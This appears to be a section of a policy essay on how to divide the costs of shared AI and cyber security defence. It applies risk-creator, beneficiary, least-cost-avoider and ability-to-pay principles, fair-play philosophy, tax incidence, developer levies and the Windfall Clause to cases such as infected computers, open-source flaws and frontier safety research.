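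Funding for public institutes that test AI models doesn't follow the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser found. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, thus began with the least public money of the three. These are only starting budgets, and American companies do much of their own testing. Britain also gained expertise and early access to models, which it did not have to share with everyone. Taxpayers funded all three institutes, whereas New York and Illinois will charge developers.

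*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) divides international safety work by how contributions combine. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended is a best-shot good, so it makes sense to concentrate money on it and share the result. Basic monitoring is closer to a weakest-link good, since unsafe development in one place can endanger people everywhere. Common testing standards need broad participation, partly because developers may otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

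Blomquist and colleagues think powerful states may pay for some AI safety work out of self-interest, as the large country does in the example, but they warn that uncoordinated action by rival powers can speed up the race between them. A state has less reason to spend money on safety if it fears that a competitor will spend its own on military AI.

Sharing the results can also be a problem, because a better understanding of how a model works may help others make it more powerful as well as safer. Governments therefore have a reason to keep some safety research secret, a reason they wouldn't have with, say, a method for cleaning infected computers. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing such work through trusted intermediaries, and sharing testing procedures and incident plans more freely because they reveal less about how to build better models.

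They also see a danger in calling AI safety a global public good. If it is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid theirs. This objection seems right about who should pay, but it doesn't change who benefits. A country can require its own developers to test their models and still ask other countries to contribute to research that all of them use.

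### Market access as a penalty

A government can't fine a foreign developer that has no business in its territory, but it can set conditions for selling there. American state laws already do this, and a developer can't escape them by moving its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws of California, New York and Illinois reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. IRMI explains that New York's law covers even models that operate only partly in the state.

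A condition on sales works when access to the market is worth more to a developer than the cost of complying. If compliance costs $20 million, a foreign developer that earns $50 million a year from the market will stay, but one that earns $5 million will leave. The departing developer's model may still endanger the country, because attackers can use it from elsewhere. Conditions on sales also do nothing about military projects or developers that publish their models for anyone to download.

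The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. Joining became more attractive as more countries joined, because those outside had fewer places to buy and sell. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to enforce, since customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals but not a model copied over the internet. Advanced computer chips are easier to control than models, and the countries that supply them could sell only to developers that accept inspections. However, rival countries would suspect the suppliers of using safety as an excuse to stay ahead.

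A country's threat to exclude a leading developer may not be credible, because its own businesses would lose tools they depend on. Similarly, a network that cut off a national carrier would anger its own customers. Large fines are more credible because they punish the developer without taking its products away from users. But the developer's home government may retaliate, and the United States has already threatened tariffs over digital rules it considers unfair to American companies.

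Poorer countries object instead that expensive audits could keep their developers out of rich markets even when the models were safe. Blomquist and colleagues compare these countries' position to that in climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their economies. If the countries that demanded the audits helped to pay for them, they would remove that barrier and strengthen some of the weaker links on which their own security depends.

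## Who should pay? Four principles tested on the cases

Arguments about who should pay for shared defence often treat three separate questions as one: who should do the work, who should bear its cost, and who should have to pay when it fails. Each can have a different answer. If a rich country pays to audit a poorer country's AI developers, for example, auditors do the work, the rich country's taxpayers bear the cost, and a developer that hides a fault may still have to pay a fine.

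Under Moore's proposal for infected computers, the internet provider does the clean-up, a fund paid for by government and software companies covers most of the cost, and the provider pays a penalty if it ignores a report. If the state reimburses a clean-up that costs 30, the provider only breaks even, so the penalty still gives it a reason to act. A state that refunds whatever the provider spends gives it no reason to economise. If the state instead pays a flat 30 for each cleaned computer, a provider that learns to do the job for 20 keeps the other 10.

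### Four ways to divide the bill

One principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay for it. Each party then owes the expected harm its conduct adds for others, so it has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Project Syndicate's *The Internet's Immune System* takes this view in its summary, which says that people can protect themselves but must pay for the costs they impose on others. The main difficulty is that several parties usually contribute to the harm. Suppose an infection does 100 of harm, and happens only because a software company left a flaw and the computer's owner ignored the update. Either party could have prevented all the harm, so each has added 100, and charging both in full would collect 200. Dividing the 100 between them requires a further rule. The attacker is most to blame but usually cannot be made to pay.

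Another principle is that those who benefit should pay in proportion to their gain. If the work's total benefit *B* exceeds its cost *C*, this leaves them all better off, because each pays only the fraction *C*/*B* of its own benefit. If 10,000 companies shared the $200,000 security review that none of them would buy alone, each would pay $20 for a benefit of $500. But a company that expects to pay according to its benefit has a reason to understate that benefit. A more serious objection is that the principle charges potential victims, since they benefit from not being attacked. A hospital would have to help pay an AI developer to make its model less useful to extortionists.

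A third principle is that the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, should pay. The work then goes to whoever does it best, and nobody has to establish fault or negotiate a price. Project Syndicate's summary also calls internet providers the best equipped to act. But being good at a job is a poor reason for having to pay for it. A company that developed a cheap way to spot hijacked agents might become responsible for stopping them, which would discourage it from developing one.

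Finally, contributions could rise with ability to pay, measured by income or wealth. A large company can afford a bill that would bankrupt a small one, and where security depends on the weakest link, the large company may be safer if it pays for its neighbour's protection. But a charge based only on wealth gives nobody a reason to be careful. It could also fall on a rich company that neither caused the danger nor gains from reducing it.

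### Does taking a benefit create a duty to contribute?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people who benefit from others' efforts owe something in return. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. In 1964 John Rawls developed this into a "duty of fair play", under which people who have accepted the benefits of a scheme must do their part in it. The duty applies only if the scheme is just, benefits everyone involved, and needs nearly everyone's cooperation. The scheme must also require some sacrifice, but people must be able to benefit without making it.

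Fair play helps explain why free-riding might be wrong even if it harms nobody. A company that reads other companies' warnings about attacks but never writes any takes nothing away from other readers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual objection is that free-riders are unfair, because they claim a privilege that they rely on others not to claim. But if no company publishes warnings, none is taking advantage of the others, so it is hard to say whom any of them has wronged. Fair play is therefore a better argument for contributing to an existing scheme than for starting one.

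Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people cannot impose duties on others just by giving them things they never asked for. He imagined that 364 of your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, broadcasting music, news and funny stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and then your own day comes. You might rather have no broadcasts than give up a day for them, and Nozick thinks you owe nothing. He draws the same conclusion about people who throw books into houses and then demand payment. A security company that fixed flaws in strangers' systems and then billed them would be in a similar position.

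Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, replies that Nozick overlooks the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. In Simmons's example, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it and refuses to pay, but once the well is finished he takes water from it every night. He never consented to the scheme, but he has accepted its benefits and owes a share of the work. Simmons thinks this share should be proportionate to the benefit, so even if Nozick's listener owed something, it might be an hour of broadcasting while the enthusiasts did a day and a half.

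Jones could easily have stayed away from the well. Other benefits, such as police patrols, are "open", meaning that people cannot avoid them without great inconvenience. Simmons thinks people can accept open benefits only if they know the benefits come from a cooperative scheme and consider them worth what they must contribute in return. Few people meet both conditions, so he concludes that fair play creates far fewer duties than Hart and Rawls supposed.

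A carmaker that builds cURL into its cars resembles Jones, since it chose and obtained the code itself. But Jones knew that his neighbours had paid for the well and expected him to contribute, whereas the carmaker can point out that cURL's developers let anyone use it for free. A duty to contribute is easier to defend if the carmaker knows how few people maintain the code and that they are asking commercial users to help. A household that receives fewer attacks because providers have cleaned strangers' computers has merely received a benefit, so on Simmons's account it owes nothing.

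His account would exempt many of the people whom shared defence protects, because they cannot practically refuse it. Other philosophers therefore drop the requirement that people accept the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* sets out George Klosko's version, in which people can owe a contribution to a good they did not choose if three conditions hold. The good must be worth what they contribute, anyone can be presumed to want it because a satisfactory life depends on it, and its benefits and burdens must be fairly distributed. A common example is a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence protects everyone or no one, and a villager who refuses to help collect wood seems to be acting unfairly. Simmons objects that such a duty rests on the importance of the good, not on fair play.

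Protecting a city's water supply from attackers is much like building the fence. Research into how models reason is a less certain case, because reasonable people disagree about how much safety it will bring. A duty to contribute doesn't by itself permit others to enforce it. The villagers could build the fence themselves and think less of the neighbour who refused. To justify force, they would also need to show that the fence is important enough and that they are unlikely to get it otherwise. Private messages failed to persuade networks to filter forged packets, and that sort of evidence would support compulsion.

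### The principles applied to four cases

The table shows who would pay under each principle. The entries are judgements, and some depend on the type of harm.

| Case | Creates the risk | Benefits from the work | Can prevent the harm most cheaply | Is most able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected home computers | Attacker, careless owner and maker of faulty software | Mostly strangers whom the computers would attack | Provider for removal; sometimes the owner for prevention | State, large software companies and large providers |
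| Open-source flaws found by AI | Author of the flaw, and partly the AI developer whose tool exposes it | Companies and people that use the code | Maintainer for the fix; sender for checking the report | Large technology companies and AI developers |
| Harmful agents | Deploying firm, model developer or attacker | Websites, bystanders and the agent's own user | Usually the deploying firm; the model developer if the deployer is the attacker | Large model developers and cloud hosts |
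| Frontier safety research | Frontier developers | The public in every country, customers and rival developers | Mostly frontier developers, which have the models | Largest developers and rich states |

The four principles differ least on who should pay for frontier safety research. Frontier developers create the risk, are usually in the best position to reduce it, and include some very rich companies. The public would pay much of the cost only under the beneficiary principle, and rival developers would still owe a share. The case for charging developers is therefore fairly strong under all four principles, although a new laboratory may have dangerous models and little income.

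The principles conflict most sharply over open-source software. A maintainer may have written the flaw and may also be the person who can fix it most cheaply. Two of the principles would therefore charge someone who gave the code away and could respond by abandoning the project. The other two would charge the large companies that use the code. Separating the three questions helps, because maintainers can write the fixes, companies that profit from the code can pay for that work, and a manufacturer that fails to install a fix can be liable for the result. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes close to this arrangement but doesn't require manufacturers to pay maintainers.

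AI also makes it harder to say who created the risk from an old flaw. Suppose criminals had a 1% yearly chance of finding the flaw, and an AI tool raises this to 20%. The software's author made the flaw, but the tool accounts for 19 of the 20 percentage points. On that basis, the tool's developer should pay a large share of the repair cost. If the tool also helps maintainers find and fix flaws before criminals find them, the developer's share should be smaller.

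In the case of home computers, a different party would pay under each principle. The beneficiary principle fits especially badly, because the victims of careless owners would pay. When a firm gives its own agent too much access, the firm would pay under both the risk-creator and least-cost-avoider principles. These two principles conflict when a criminal deploys the agent, because the model developer may then be the only party able to prevent the harm or pay for it.

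### Who pays after prices change

The company that pays a bill may recover part of it from its customers. How much it recovers depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Economists measure this response by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. In a competitive market, buyers bear roughly this share of a small charge on each sale:

buyers' share = *S*/(*S* + *D*)

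Here *S* is the elasticity of supply and *D* that of demand, ignoring its minus sign.

Suppose every internet provider must pay 1.50 per customer towards clean-ups. Households need a connection, so *D* is only 0.5, while *S* is 2. Buyers then bear 2/2.5 of the charge, or 80%. The price rises by 1.20 and providers lose 0.30 per customer. If only one provider has to pay, its customers can switch to a rival, so demand for its service is much more elastic. With *D* at 8, its customers bear 20% of the charge and the provider loses 1.20 per customer. These elasticities are invented, but they show why a company may accept a charge on its whole industry and oppose the same charge if it alone has to pay.

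A flat yearly fee, by contrast, doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so a company that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to raise it. The owners bear the fee unless it drives some companies out of the market and leaves the rest with less competition.

A provider that passes a cost on to its customers still has an incentive to be careful. If it owes 100 for each infection it ignores and can clean one for 30, it saves 70 by cleaning it, whatever its customers pay. Higher prices may even put the cost on the people who use a risky product, which is consistent with the risk-creator principle. But they can defeat a charge based on ability to pay, because if developers raise the price of their models to recover a levy, hospitals and small businesses that use those models will pay part of it. An unpaid maintainer can't pass on any cost, because the software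 is free.

### The case for public money

Some industry bodies want governments to pay for security that companies have too little reason to buy. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, argues that private companies are now on the front line of national defence, though operating in a market never equipped them to cope with attacks by foreign states. Much of the benefit of a firm's security goes to its partners, its sector and other internet users. Clinton proposes a "social contract" in which boards take responsibility for AI security and companies adopt practices that independent assessments have shown to be cost-effective.

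Clinton suggests incentives for companies that meet a set standard: preference in government purchasing, protection from liability, a public backstop for insurance, and grants or tax relief for smaller firms. He says the incentives must suit each industry and be large enough to change behaviour. He also accepts some regulation, as long as it avoids duplication and expires if its costs exceed its benefits.

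The argument from spillovers supports a smaller subsidy than companies might like. Suppose a defence costs a firm 10 and is worth 6 to the firm and 9 to everyone else. A subsidy of slightly more than 4 is enough to make the firm buy it. If the state pays the full 10, it spends nearly 6 more than necessary. If the defence is worth 12 to the firm, the firm would buy it anyway, and the whole subsidy is wasted. Rewarding every company that meets a standard would pay many of them for what they already do. Grants to small utilities are easier to justify, because Clinton is probably right that they often lack money more than willingness.

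Protection from liability is a subsidy that victims pay for. If it saves a company 5 in expected damages, the victims lose 5 in expected compensation. It may look cheaper because it needs no public budget.

Whether public money is fair also depends on where the danger comes from. A power company that defends itself against a foreign state benefits its neighbours, whereas a developer that stops its own agents from breaking into other companies' computers is only avoiding harm to them. If avoiding harm counted as a benefit to be paid for, Hugging Face would have owed OpenAI something for every month in which OpenAI's agents did not attack it. The case for a subsidy is therefore much weaker for frontier developers than for the organisations they may endanger.

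### Levies on developers

Supporters of levies would charge the companies that create the risk. Moore's fund would collect from software companies, and Trout's charge for uninsurable risks would fall on AI developers. The fees in New York and Illinois are a narrower version, since they fund only the regulator.

The effect of a levy depends on what it is based on. Suppose a fund needs $100 million a year from two developers. Developer A earns $9 billion and causes an expected $60 million of harm to outsiders, while Developer B earns $1 billion and causes an expected $40 million.

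| Basis of the levy | A pays | B pays | B's saving if it halves its expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Expected harm | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |

If B could halve the harm for $5 million, only the levy on harm would give it a reason to do so. But nobody can yet measure expected harm from AI with much confidence, whereas revenue appears in a company's accounts. Charging for each reported incident would be simpler than estimating harm, but it would encourage developers to report less. A levy on revenue is probably good enough to fund a regulator or a shared set of tests. To make developers more careful, a government would need charges based on what outside inspectors find, or penalties for particular failures.

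### A pledge to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. The idea combines ability to pay with the view that humanity bears the risks of developing advanced AI. A longer report of the same name (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes the pledge as voluntary but binding once signed, and defines a windfall as profits of roughly 1% of the world's yearly output or more.

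The 2019 paper offers a provisional scale that works like income tax. Each rate applies only to the profits within its band.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $800 million. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance of such success and calculate that the promise would cost about $649 million in 2019. At a discount rate of exactly 10%, the figure should be nearer $1.1 billion, but that is still little for a large company. They argue that, under American law, a company's gift is judged by its expected cost when it is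 promised, so directors can defend signing early. The same promise becomes much more expensive once a windfall looks likely.

The obvious alternative to a pledge is a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax may be better overall, but a pledge needs only the companies' agreement and can send money across borders. For shared defence, the pledge has a serious drawback. The money arrives only after a company has succeeded, so it cannot pay for the tests and repairs needed beforehand.

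The pledge might still make developers more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to an earlier model of an AI race. In that model, a company can go faster by taking less care, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. When all the companies know one another's abilities, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The value of *e* measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

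Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.8. The chance of avoiding disaster is 25%. Then suppose the winner must donate half the prize to causes that every company values 80% as much as having the money itself. Losing is less bad because the loser also values those causes, and the model's formula reduces *e* to 0.44. The leader can be more careful, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45%. If the whole prize is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, even though it gives half the prize away, and the second company's rises from 0.05 to 0.23.

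Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from signing the pledge in many versions of the race, especially the most dangerous ones. To prevent free-riding, they would make the pledge binding only if every competitor signs. Their result also requires companies to believe that the winner will pay, but a winner that rich might be able to obstruct the courts. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, questions whether English courts would award adequate damages if a company broke its promise.

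*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the pledge could instead worsen the race, and that it would mainly benefit companies' managers by giving them more power than they would have under ordinary corporate governance. In the model, if the winner's managers could spend the donations as they liked, and rivals disliked this as much as letting the winner keep the money, losing would be as bad as before and nobody would have a new reason to slow down. The pledge could calm the race only if the donations went to causes that the losing companies also valued, so somebody other than the winner would probably have to choose the causes.
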